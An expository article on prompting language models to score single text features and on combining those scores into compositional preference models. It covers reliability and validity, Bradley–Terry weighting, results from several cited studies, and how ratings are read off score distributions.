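# Prompted Language Models as Zero-Shot Feature Scorers and the Reliability of Their Numbers

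## What it means to have a language model score one property of a text

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can also follow instructions, so people can ask it to rate a text on one property, such as readability or factual accuracy, and answer with a number. The model is then called a *scorer*, the property a *feature*, and the number a *feature score*. This method is appealing mainly because a paragraph of instructions replaces a panel of human raters or a model built to measure that property.

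The practice has spread well beyond chatbots. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), models scored campaign advertisements for negativity, survey answers for fear of immigration and congressional statements for grandstanding. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined seven models that rated summaries, dialogue and generated images. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) added several feature scores together to predict which of two replies a person would prefer.

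### From next-token probabilities to a rating

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. Given a text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, and it has no built-in measure of readability. To write a sentence, software repeatedly picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model produces a rating the same way it produces other text. Go and colleagues used a prompt that names the feature (for readability, whether the reply "is easy to read and not too technical for the original poster"), defines 1 as very difficult to read and 10 as very easy, includes the conversation and the reply, limits the answer to a number, and ends with "Answer:". The most likely continuation is then a number. Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 0.55, 8 a probability of 0.25 and 6 a probability of 0.15, with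 the last 0.05 spread over other numbers and stray words. The probabilities of the possible ratings make up the *score distribution*. Go and colleagues always took the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding and here gives 7. Other options are to draw a number at random in proportion to the probabilities, or to average the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Licht and colleagues ended their scale at 9 because some models split two-digit numbers such as 10 into two tokens.

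This is *zero-shot* prompting, in which the prompt contains instructions but no worked examples, and nobody has trained the model for this task. A five-shot prompt would add five texts with their ratings. Without examples, the model's only guidance on what separates a 6 from a 7 is the wording of the two endpoints and whatever it learned in training about how people assign ratings.

### One reply, rated in five ways

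In an example from Go and colleagues, a user asks, "What things can I create with java programming?" One candidate reply is the single word "Robots". Another explains in a full sentence that Java is used to create computer applications. The table compares prompted scoring of "Robots" with four related methods. The outputs are invented to show the form each method produces.

| Method | What the model receives | Output for "Robots" | What it takes to build |
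|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted scorer for readability | Instruction, question, reply | 8 out of 10 | An instruction |
| Classifier trained for readability | Reply | "Readable", probability 0.91 | Texts that people have labelled for readability |
| Standard preference model | Question, reply | −1.3, without a unit | Many human choices between replies |
| Pairwise comparison | Instruction, question, both replies | "The other reply is better" | An instruction |
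| Single overall rating | Instruction, question, reply | 3 out of 10 | An instruction |

Scoring features separately is useful because a poor answer can still be easy to read, and a single quality score would hide that. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that Go and colleagues used as a scorer, gave the two replies the same readability score, 0.559 standard deviations above the average reply in the training data. On factuality, it gave the full sentence 1.690 and "Robots" −0.569.

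A trained classifier or regression model measures only the feature it was trained on, and training it requires labelled data. Licht and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a model far smaller than the ones they prompted, on 2,000 human comparisons per feature. They then checked how closely its ranking of texts matched the human ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. The fine-tuned model scored 0.89 for immigration fear, 0.89 for advertisement negativity and 0.73 for grandstanding. The best prompted models, given five worked examples, scored 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66. The advantage of prompting is that a new feature requires only one new sentence, not that the measurements are inherently better.

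Prompted scoring of one text at a time is *pointwise*. In *pairwise* scoring, two texts appear in the same prompt, and the model either picks one or scores each. Go and colleagues, for example, also used a pairwise prompt that shows two replies together and requests a 1-to-10 score for each. They averaged the scores over both orders because models tend to favour whichever reply comes first. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes the trade-off between the two methods. A pointwise scorer has nothing to compare with and may miss subtle differences, while a pairwise prompt amplifies unimportant differences in tone or style and can produce circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Pointwise scores can't form a circle, since numbers have an order. Pointwise scoring also needs fewer model calls, because a thousand texts need a thousand ratings but allow almost half a million pairs.

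Licht and colleagues found that asking a model to rate one text at a time worked at least as well as asking it to compare pairs on their three datasets, when the rating prompts included five worked examples and each score was a probability-weighted average of the possible ratings. People, by contrast, usually find comparison easier than rating.

A single overall rating is the strongest alternative to scoring separate features, because it uses the same scorer and the same kind of prompt but asks a broader question. Go and colleagues tested it with Flan-T5-XL, a small open model, as the scorer. Each method picked the best of 16 candidate replies, and another model, Claude 2, compared the pick with a random candidate. Picks by the "helpfulness" score alone won 70.7% of the time, and picks by all fourteen features together won 74.2%. With standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 percentage points, this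 gap is only weak evidence that separate features lead to better picks. The case for them depends more on being able to see what went into the judgement than on this result.

### Preference data and the logistic model

The standard preference model in the table learns from *preference data*. Each record holds a query, two replies to it, and which reply a person chose. Go and colleagues sampled 20,000 such records from each of two public collections, one of conversations with an AI assistant and one of questions from online forums. The records contain no ratings of how good each reply is, so a model has to infer scores from the choices.

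The usual bridge is a logistic model. Write $R(y)$ for the score of reply $y$ to query $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y_1) - R(y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The difference in scores equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so evidence on this scale adds up. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking from paired comparisons. A standard preference model is trained by fine-tuning a language model, with an extra output for $R$, to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

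The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and the −1.3 in the table means nothing on its own. The records also compare only replies to the same query, so they can't show how a score for a question about Java relates to one for a question about history. A pointwise feature score, by contrast, is supposed to be comparable across queries, so that an 8 for readability means the same thing whatever the query was, but it may not be.

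### Error, reliability and validity

People who measure things for a living split a measurement into what is there and what went wrong:

$$X = \tau + b + e.$$

$X$ is the model's score, $\tau$ is the text's true level of the property, $b$ is the systematic error and $e$ is the random error. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably.

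Leniency is a typical systematic error. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed short science answers with a known correct verdict on each of ten checklist points and had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. On the 180 answers with usable output, the model credited an average of 0.46 points too many per answer. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

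Zhu could compute this because the answers came with a known $\tau$. There is no known $\tau$ for readability or helpfulness, so researchers use human ratings instead, which have their own errors. Licht and colleagues report that human scores from direct expert ratings and human scores from pairwise comparisons correlate at 0.85 for advertisement negativity and 0.77 for immigration fear.

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that is not random error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, give the classical form:

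$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2(T)}{\sigma^2(X)} = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2(e)}{\sigma^2(X)}.$$

The $T$ here is the "true score" of test theory. Despite its name, it is the average score over many repetitions, not the real level of the property. In the notation above, $T = \tau + b$, so the true score includes the systematic error, and measuring reliability cannot reveal it. Lee and Harris note that bias that varies from case to case adds to true-score variance and so raises reliability. A scorer that consistently overrates long replies may therefore look more reliable.

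Herman and Choi (2012), in *Validation of ELA and Mathematics Assessments*, describe *validity* as the degree to which an assessment measures what it claims to measure and serves its intended purpose, and they attribute it to a particular use of the scores, not to the instrument. In the advertisement data of Licht and colleagues, two prompted models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, ranked the advertisements about equally well without worked examples (correlations with the human ranking of 0.91 and 0.89), but the typical error of Llama's scores was more than twice as large (0.29 against 0.13). Llama's scores would be adequate for ranking the advertisements but much less suitable for measuring how far apart two of them are.

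Two artificial scorers show how the definitions come apart.

The first scorer always outputs 7, so it has no random error. Its reliability is still undefined, because the scores have no variance and the formula divides zero by zero. Its systematic error for each text is the difference between 7 and the correct score. The score carries no information about any text, and if it is the only input to the logistic model, the model gives every pair of replies a probability of 0.5.

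The second scorer is right on average but erratic. Suppose the real levels of the texts have a standard deviation of 2 and the random errors do too. Reliability is then $4/(4+4) = 0.5$. If the errors follow a bell curve, one reading of each text will rank a text of level 6 above a text of level 7 about 36% of the time. Averaging four independent readings of each text cuts the error variance from 4 to 1 and raises reliability to 0.8. Averaging does not help the scorer that always outputs 7.

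Reliability also depends on how much the scored texts differ from one another. A scorer with an error variance of 1 has a reliability of 0.8 on texts whose true scores have a variance of 4, but 0.2 on texts whose true scores have a variance of 0.25. In a simulation by Zhu with the rate of wrong verdicts fixed at 4.72%, a common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed. Choi and colleagues interpret a reliability of 0.7 as 70% real differences in quality and 30% measurement error, and they take values below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to serve as a scorer. Zhu objects that the coefficient partly reflects the texts, which follows from the formula for reliability. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the spread of the scored texts is reported with it.

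One scorer can have several correctly computed reliabilities, because the definitions leave open what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris stress that no definition is universally correct and that the investigator decides which conditions may vary. Someone who runs the same prompt ten times treats only the randomness of token selection as error. Choi and colleagues instead kept that randomness low and varied the prompt with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. An effect of wording is systematic error in the first design, where the wording never changes, and random error in the second.

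Building a preference score from such numbers requires knowing whether a number is repeatable, whether it measures the property it is named for, and how its errors affect the preference score. Answering the first two questions does not answer the third. If a scorer rates every reply half a point too high, the error cancels when the logistic model subtracts one reply's score from the other's. If it overrates only long replies, the error remains when a long reply is compared with a short one, and it counts as evidence that people prefer the long one.

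## How compositional preference models turn feature scores into a preference score

A compositional preference model (CPM) keeps the logistic model of preference, but its score $R$ is a weighted sum of feature scores rather than the direct output of a fine-tuned model. Training fits only the weights to people's choices and leaves the feature scorer unchanged.

Go and colleagues fitted separate CPMs to two preference datasets: HH-RLHF, which contains replies from an AI assistant, and SHP, which contains replies that people wrote on internet forums.

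### The prompts and the features

All the feature prompts use one template, with blanks for the feature's description and the meanings of 1 and 10. Only the framing differs between the collections. The HH-RLHF version introduces a conversation with an AI assistant, and the SHP version introduces a Reddit post and a reply.

Go and colleagues chose thirteen features by hand, aiming to cover what people care about without too much overlap. They also used the reply's length in tokens, which software can count without a scorer, because it helped on SHP. The table gives the two ends of each scale and the weights fitted to HH-RLHF with GPT-3.5 as the scorer.

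| Feature | 1 means | 10 means | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | not helpful | very helpful | 0.246 |
| enough-detail | too little detail | very detailed | 0.235 |
| factuality | egregiously incorrect | fully correct | 0.187 |
| readability | very difficult to read | very easy to read | 0.184 |
| length in tokens | (a count) | (a count) | 0.101 |
| specificity | too vague | very specific | 0.094 |
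| biased | very biased | not biased at all | 0.086 |
| relevance | off-topic | very relevant | 0.071 |
| easy-to-understand | very difficult | very easy | 0.069 |
| fail-to-consider-context | ignores the asker's context | takes it into account | 0.043 |
| too-long | too long | not too long | 0.016 |
| repetitive | very repetitive | not repetitive | 0.014 |
| intent | fails to understand the asker | understands perfectly | −0.008 |
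| fail-to-consider-individual-preferences | ignores the asker's preferences | takes them into account | −0.056 |

Some feature names are misleading. A high score for "biased" means that the reply is not biased, and "too-long", "repetitive" and the two "fail-to-consider" features are reversed in the same way. These five prompts describe a flaw but assign high scores to its absence. For example, the scorer must judge whether the reply "is too long" and answer 10 if it is not. A scorer that responds mainly to the description would reverse the scores. The fitted weight could correct for this by turning negative if it happened for every reply, but not if it happened for only some.

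People compared the replies in both collections by how helpful they were, so the "helpfulness" feature is close to the overall question that the other features are supposed to break down. Helpfulness also has the largest weight.

The scorer rates each feature in a separate call, so the prompt for one rating never includes another. This takes 13 calls for a reply and 26 for a pair, or 520,000 for the 20,000 pairs sampled from each collection. Because of the cost, Go and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with no more than 16 candidate replies per query, compared with up to 256 for Flan-T5-XL. Each call uses greedy decoding and returns one rating, without showing how close the second most likely rating was in probability.

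### From ratings to weights

Ratings for different features are hard to add up as they stand, because a scorer may spread its factuality ratings over the whole scale and bunch its ratings for detail in the middle. Go and colleagues therefore standardise each feature. If $s_c(y)$ is the rating of reply $y$ on feature $c$, and $m_c$ and $d_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature in the training data, the standardised score is

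$$r_c(y) = \frac{s_c(y) - m_c}{d_c}.$$

A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average training reply, whatever the feature. With a weight $\lambda_c$ for each feature, the preference score and the predicted probability are

$$R(y) = \sum_{c=1}^{14} \lambda_c\, r_c(y), \qquad p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_c \lambda_c \left(r_c(y_1) - r_c(y_2)\right)}}.$$

To find the weights, Go and colleagues subtract one reply's fourteen scores from the other's and fit a logistic regression that uses the differences to predict which reply the person chose. The means $m_c$ cancel in the subtraction. They matter only for the preference score of a single reply, which they set to 0 when the reply is average on every feature.

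The fit is regularised, which means that it trades accuracy on the training pairs against the size of the weights. In symbols, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(\text{chosen}_i \succ \text{rejected}_i) + \alpha\,\Omega(\lambda),$$

where $\Omega$ is either the sum of the absolute weights ($L_1$) or the sum of their squares ($L_2$). Go and colleagues picked the type of penalty and its strength $\alpha$ by five-fold cross-validation: they fitted the model on four fifths of the training data, checked it on the remaining fifth, and rotated. They describe the penalty as a way to select the most important features. An $L_1$ penalty can do that, because it can push weights to exactly zero, but all fourteen weights in the table are different from zero. Nothing was left out, although the last few features hardly count.

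Each weight gives the effect of one feature with the other thirteen held fixed. Several features overlap, so taking the asker's preferences into account may explain little beyond what helpfulness, detail and relevance already explain. Its slightly negative weight therefore doesn't show that people dislike it.

The weights add up to 1.28, so even a reply that exceeds another by one standard deviation on every feature, including length, has only a 78% predicted chance of being the one people choose.

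### Two replies about the Mona Lisa

In one example from Go and colleagues, a user asks for some history of the *Mona Lisa*. The first reply says the painting is in the Louvre and attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci. The second, about twice as long, says that "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted it in the late 18th century and that its name comes from a story about Leonardo. The paper gives the standardised GPT-3.5 scores of both replies on five features. The last column shows the difference between the two replies' scores multiplied by the feature's weight.

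| Feature | Weight | First reply | Second reply | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.909 | 0.859 | 0.258 |
| readability | 0.184 | 0.880 | 0.239 | 0.118 |
| enough-detail | 0.235 | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0 |
| factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.278 | 0.264 |
| fail-to-consider-context | 0.043 | 2.588 | −0.239 | 0.122 |

The weighted scores add up to about 1.51 for the first reply and 0.74 for the second. The logistic formula converts the difference of 0.76 into a probability of 0.68 that a person prefers the first reply. These totals do not come from the paper and use only five of the fourteen features, so the full model's prediction may differ.

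The possible difference depends on the nine missing weights, whose absolute values add up to 0.515. If the second reply scored one standard deviation higher than the first on each of those features (or lower where the weight is negative), the first reply's lead would shrink to about 0.25 and its probability of being preferred to 0.56. Length, at least, favours the second reply.

The two replies in the example have the same score for detail, and the false one is above average on every printed feature except context. Factuality contributes most to the difference in their preference scores, followed closely by helpfulness. Context has by far the largest gap in standardised scores, but its weight is so small that it contributes less than half as much as factuality.

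### Converting standardised scores back to raw points

Readers can recover the original ratings from the standardised scores with simple arithmetic. Across all the examples that Go and colleagues print, the factuality score takes six values: −0.851, −0.569, 0.278, 0.843, 1.408 and 1.690. The gaps between them are all multiples of 0.282, allowing for rounding, and the lowest and highest values are nine such steps apart. The ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so each step is at least one point, and the nine steps together can span at most nine points. One step must therefore be one point, which makes −0.851 a rating of 1 and 1.690 a rating of 10.

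GPT-3.5's factuality ratings therefore had a mean of about 4.0 and a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. In the *Mona Lisa* pair, the correct reply got 10 and the false one got 5. The paper contains two more replies to the same query. One correctly places the painting in the 16th century but wrongly attributes it to Gian Lorenzo Bernini. It got 1, four points less than the reply that was wrong about both the painter and the century.

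The printed scores for the other four features don't reach both ends of the scale, so their ratings are uncertain by a point or two. The differences between the two replies are still exact, because one step equals one point by the same reasoning. The first reply leads by three points on helpfulness, two on readability, five on factuality and six on context.

The conversion also changes how the weights compare. Per standard deviation, detail counts only a little more than factuality (0.235 against 0.187). But the detail ratings varied less, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the gap is wider per point. One extra point adds 0.116 to the preference score for detail, 0.086 for helpfulness, 0.059 for readability, 0.053 for factuality and 0.020 for context.

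Suppose two replies have the same scores on everything except factuality, where one has a 10 and the other a 1. The model gives the correct reply a 62% chance of being preferred, and if the false reply scored four points higher on detail, the two would be almost even. In practice, a false reply will usually lose points on helpfulness too. But the weights describe what people chose rather than what they should have chosen, so anyone who wants correct answers to win reliably would have to raise the factuality weight by hand.

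### Picking the best of sixteen replies

The win rate is how often Claude 2 preferred the reply that the preference model picked as the best of 16 over a random reply. A preference model that picked at random would get about 0.5. Flan-T5-Large (780 million parameters) wrote the replies. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Preference model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| CPM, GPT-3.5 as scorer (one run) | 0.810 | 0.672 |
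| CPM, Flan-T5-XL as scorer | 0.742 (0.034) | 0.580 (0.045) |
| Standard preference model, Flan-T5-XL | 0.588 (0.030) | 0.564 (0.037) |
| Reference model trained on more data | 0.829 (0.050) | 0.619 (0.060) |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because both methods use the same language model and preference data. On HH-RLHF the CPM leads by 0.154, more than three times the standard error of the difference. On SHP it leads by only 0.016, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 does better on both collections, but its figures come from a single run, and Go and colleagues advise caution in interpreting them.

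The reference models in the last row are also standard preference models, but other developers fine-tuned them on larger datasets. On HH-RLHF, the reference model matches the best CPM. So the test shows only that a weighted sum of feature scores did better than one particular standard model trained on a fairly small dataset, not better than standard preference models in general.

Go and colleagues list the lack of human judgments of these replies as a limitation. They chose Claude 2 as the judge because it had not served as a scorer and so would not share GPT-3.5's particular preferences. The instruction is more of a problem, because it asks Claude 2 to rate the replies' "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details", and each of these has a close counterpart among the thirteen features. A standard model that had learned to pick replies for other qualities people like would get no credit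 for that here.

The reply generator was also weak. Its printed answers include "Robots", "angel" and "a bad businessman". Picking the best of sixteen such replies involves a lot of rejecting fragments and obvious falsehoods, and a preference model can be good at this without being able to rank two competent answers. The scorers, a 3-billion-parameter model and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, are far weaker than the models available in 2026. This suggests that the results could understate how well the method would work now, since Go and colleagues found that larger scorers gave higher win rates.

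### How much the choice of features adds

In slides for the 2024 ICLR conference, Go and colleagues credit the results to human prior knowledge about which features determine preferences, and they call this knowledge "robustly helpful". The idea is that a standard model has to learn from the data what people care about and may fit chance patterns in the sample. A CPM starts from a list of sensible candidates and learns only fourteen weights.

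Their own test with different numbers of features offers limited support. Using Flan-T5-XL as the scorer, they started with helpfulness alone and added the other features in order of weight.

| Number of features | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (helpfulness) | 0.707 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.754 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.735 | 0.037 |
| 14 | 0.742 | 0.034 |

The largest gap in the table, between one feature and six, is 0.047, about the size of its standard error. The paper also gives the number of runs as five in one place and ten in another. These figures don't show that six features are better than fourteen.

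The standard model reached 0.588, while helpfulness alone reached 0.707. A single broad question therefore accounts for 0.119 of the CPM's 0.154 lead over the standard model, and the other thirteen features account for at most 0.035. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking a pretrained language model for a rating at all. Go and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote that their preference data may have been too small for the standard model, while the prompted model could draw on what it had learned in pretraining.

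Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, tested the value of a hand-picked list more directly. From each collection they took 1,000 replies that people had preferred. They had GPT-4o propose features by comparing these texts, removed duplicates, and kept the features that best helped a language model predict the texts. They did not select features for how well they distinguished preferred replies from rejected ones. Much as in the original procedure, GPT-4 then rated replies from 1 to 10 on each of these features and on the fourteen from Go and colleagues. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs where the model predicted the human choice. For the win rate, GPT-4 Turbo compared the best reply with another, and the replies again came from Flan-T5-Large.

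| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-picked | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

With fourteen features each, the human list gives accuracy 3.4 percentage points higher on HH-RLHF and no higher on SHP. This suggests that prior knowledge about preferences helps, but a longer list not chosen by hand is nearly as accurate.

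The table also gives reason to doubt win rates as a measure. On SHP, going from 14 to 50 discovered features raises accuracy by two points but lowers the win rate by more than thirteen. On HH-RLHF, the five-feature model is the least accurate at predicting human preferences but has the highest win rate. A language model's judgments of responses picked from a weak generator's output evidently measure something other than agreement with people, and the original argument for CPMs relies largely on such judgments.

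Prior knowledge should help most when data are scarce. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of this in *JudgeProfile*. They collected 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public sources and had 21 current models compare each pair on 87 attributes, one attribute at a time. For each source, they then fitted logistic weights to the reference labels, which came from people, AI systems or benchmarks. They also fine-tuned four of the models on the same labels. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out pairs, first with 256 labels per source and then with all the training labels.

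| Scorer | Fine-tuned, 256 | Weights, 256 | Fine-tuned, all | Weights, all | Six attributes, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.70 | 67.78 | 72.94 | 69.49 | 68.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.43 | 70.80 | 73.50 | 71.58 | 70.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.96 | 72.46 | 75.65 | 74.29 | 73.26 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 64.81 | 70.16 | 68.48 | 72.04 | 70.69 |

Fitting only the weights works better than fine-tuning for all four models when labels are few, but fine-tuning works better for three of them when all the labels are used. Assuming that preference is a weighted sum of features saves data at first, but later keeps the model from learning what such a sum cannot express. The claim of Go and colleagues holds up in this narrower form, which explains why their CPM beat a standard model trained on little data but not the reference model.

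The last column shows the fit repeated with only the six attributes that had the largest weights. This fit scores 0.6 to 1.4 points lower than the one with all 87, so long lists add little here too. But identifying those six took all the training labels, and someone with 256 labels would not know which to keep.

### What later systems kept and changed

The basic method of 2023, in which a language model assesses each of several named properties separately and weights are fitted to known preferences, is still in use, but the hand-written list of properties has not lasted as well. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) has a model extract between 5 and 15 criteria from each of 1,000 human-labelled pairs and merge the thousands of results into a list of 20. DeepSeek-V3 then scores replies from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and a Bradley–Terry regression supplies the weights.

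Roy and colleagues compared this list with those of five other methods on four preference datasets. Cross-validated accuracy ranged from 61.4% to 69.5% and depended little on the number of criteria. The most accurate method used about six criteria on average. A list of four criteria, which a model wrote from a description of the task without seeing any preferences, reached 66.5%, the same as the 20 mined criteria. Roy and colleagues also found that their mining favours criteria on which two replies often differ, such as length, even when the longer reply wins only about half the time. After they removed the criteria that did not favour the preferred reply often enough, accuracy rose to 68.5%.

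Cao and colleagues replaced the 1-to-10 rating with comparisons in which the scorer picks which of two replies has more of an attribute, with each pair shown in both orders. *From Weights to Words* (2026) also uses comparisons, because a scorer's use of a numerical scale can drift from one option to the next. It collects about 30 comparisons per option on each dimension, discards those that change when the order is reversed, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to turn the rest into numerical scores. A linear regression with an $L_2$ penalty then combines the dimensions. The method gives each option its own score, which comparisons alone don't provide, but it requires many more calls.

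The weighted sum relies on the strong assumption that an extra point for detail adds the same amount to the preference score in a one-line answer as in an essay, and for every query. Cao and colleagues suggest this may be why fine-tuning overtakes fitted weights when labels are plentiful. Even the sign of a weight can depend on the dataset, since preferred replies tend to be more verbose in one of their data sources and less verbose in another.

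In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) kept ten separately prompted scorers but replaced the sum with more flexible models. The plain average of the ten scores explained 49.8% of the variance in the target ratings, and the best linear baseline explained 54.4%. A generalised additive model, which fits a curve for each feature instead of a straight line, explained 57.5%, and a small neural network explained 57.8%. The gain from curves may be smaller than this suggests, because the linear baseline, as described, rescales the average and does not give each feature its own weight. The target ratings also came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, not from people.

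Rubric scoring does not use fitted weights. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), current methods write a new list of yes-or-no criteria for each query, have a model check them one by one, and usually average the answers with equal weights. These criteria can be much more specific than "factuality", for instance whether a reply names the right painter. But when a criterion applies to only one query, there are no past human choices from which to learn its weight. Equal weights also count an uncertain verdict as much as a confident one, which is the paper's main criticism.

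Splitting the judgement also doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a logistic regression on nine rubric features predicted which of two long answers people preferred with an accuracy of 0.68. GPT-4o reached 0.69 when asked directly for the better answer, and two other models reached 0.68. With similar accuracy, the regression also provides the nine feature scores behind each prediction. The work of Cao and colleagues suggests that such a breakdown can be informative. When two models disagreed about which reply was better, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons where both gave consistent answers. Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that matter most, at 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer.

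## How the number is read off and whether it repeats

Two models often give different scores for a feature such as factual accuracy, and a single model can also give the same reply a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. How often a model's score changes between runs depends partly on how software turns the score distribution into one number.

### Four ways to read the same distribution

Suppose the scorer rates two replies, A and B, and gives a score of 7 a probability of 0.55 for both. The remaining 0.45 goes to 8 for A and to 6 for B.

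| Read-off | Reply A | Reply B | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable number (mode) | 7 | 7 | One call |
| One sampled number | 7 or 8 | 7 or 6 | One call |
| Average of 20 samples | 7.45, give or take 0.11 | 6.55, give or take 0.11 | Twenty calls |
| Probability-weighted mean | 7.45 | 6.55 | One call and access to the probabilities |

Greedy decoding returns the mode, so the replies tie. With one sampled number each, A leads 70% of the time and ties with B the other 30%. The probability-weighted mean multiplies each number by its probability and adds up the results:

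$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,p(k).$$

For A, the probability-weighted average is $7 \times 0.55 + 8 \times 0.45 = 7.45$. The average of many sampled scores approaches the same value, so when the probabilities are available, a single call can replace repeated sampling.

### Why the mean usually beats the mode

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mode and the mean using four scorers: GPT-4o and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 2,985 pairs of replies from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judgements were unanimous. The scorers rated replies from 1 to 9 one at a time, rated both in one prompt, or named the better one, each with and without a short written explanation first. A method earned one point for picking the preferred reply and half a point for a tie. The mean was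 more accurate in 92 of the 120 comparisons, counting the four parts of RewardBench separately.

Only 40 of these cases are pointwise. In the printed results, the mean does better in 33 of them, worse in six and equally well in one. It does better in 19 of the 20 cases without written explanations. The next table covers pointwise scoring on RewardBench. Spread is the average standard deviation of the score distribution, converted here to points on the nine-point scale.

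| Scorer | Explanation first | Spread | Ties between modes | Accuracy of mode | Accuracy of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.82 | 17% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.31 | 13% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 0.81 | 35% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 0.48 | 27% | 69.6% | 72.7% |

Ties explain nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the mean and the mode. When GPT-4o scored without an explanation and the modes tied, the mean picked the preferred reply 72% of the time, while a tie counts as 50%. A gain of 22 points on 17% of the pairs is 3.7 points overall, close to the observed 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, against an observed 7.1. Where the modes differed, the two methods were almost equally accurate. Most of the useful information is in the mean's fractional part, since rounding the mean to a whole number cut accuracy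 to 85.2% for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Llama.

In a compositional preference model, a tie on a feature adds nothing to the predicted preference. Go and colleagues used greedy decoding, and their two *Mona Lisa* replies received identical scores for detail. The underlying probabilities might have separated the two replies.

The mean also has drawbacks. It treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which the mode and the median don't require. It can also be a number that the scorer would never give. For example, if 3 and 9 each have a probability of one half, the mean is 6. Wang and colleagues found few such two-peaked distributions on the nine-point scale. For pointwise scores, the probability they would have to add to leave a single peak averaged 4% of the total or less.

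Their pointwise prompt requests only one overall rating. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (Zawistowski, 2024) tested separate features, using 1,600 news summaries that people had rated for fluency, relevance, consistency and coherence. Open models gave their scores as letters from A to E, standing for 1 to 5. At ordinary settings they put nearly all the probability on one letter, so the mean was almost identical to the mode.

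Zawistowski therefore raised the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. If $l_i$ is the model's raw output for token $i$, the probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 10$, odds of 99 to 1 shrink to about 1.6 to 1. If a score of 4 had a probability of 0.99 and a score of 3 had 0.01, the mean score would move from 3.99 to about 3.61. With this change, the correlation between the human ratings and the scores from Mixtral, the largest model tested, rose from 0.457 to 0.555 for relevance and from 0.222 to 0.392 for fluency.

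Such gains may come partly from cancelling a bias towards certain positions in the list of answers. For the smaller Mistral 7B, the correlation for relevance was 0.064 with the mode and 0.284 with the mean. Averaging over two prompts that listed the answers in opposite orders raised these to 0.245 and 0.295, leaving the mean only a small advantage. A temperature of 10 is also arbitrary, and the flattened probabilities no longer match how often the scorer would give each rating.

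A wide score distribution is a weak sign that people find a text hard to rate, and only for some features. Wang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 replies with several human ratings per feature. For GPT-4o, the spread of the score distribution correlated with the spread of the human ratings at 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness and 0.32 for coherence, but at about zero for complexity and verbosity.

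### Scores that follow written reasoning

A model that writes an explanation before its score produces a narrower distribution of scores. In the table above, GPT-4o's spread falls from 0.82 to 0.31 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the model's commitment to one line of reasoning. For example, once it has written that a reply contains a serious factual error, it will almost certainly give a low score.

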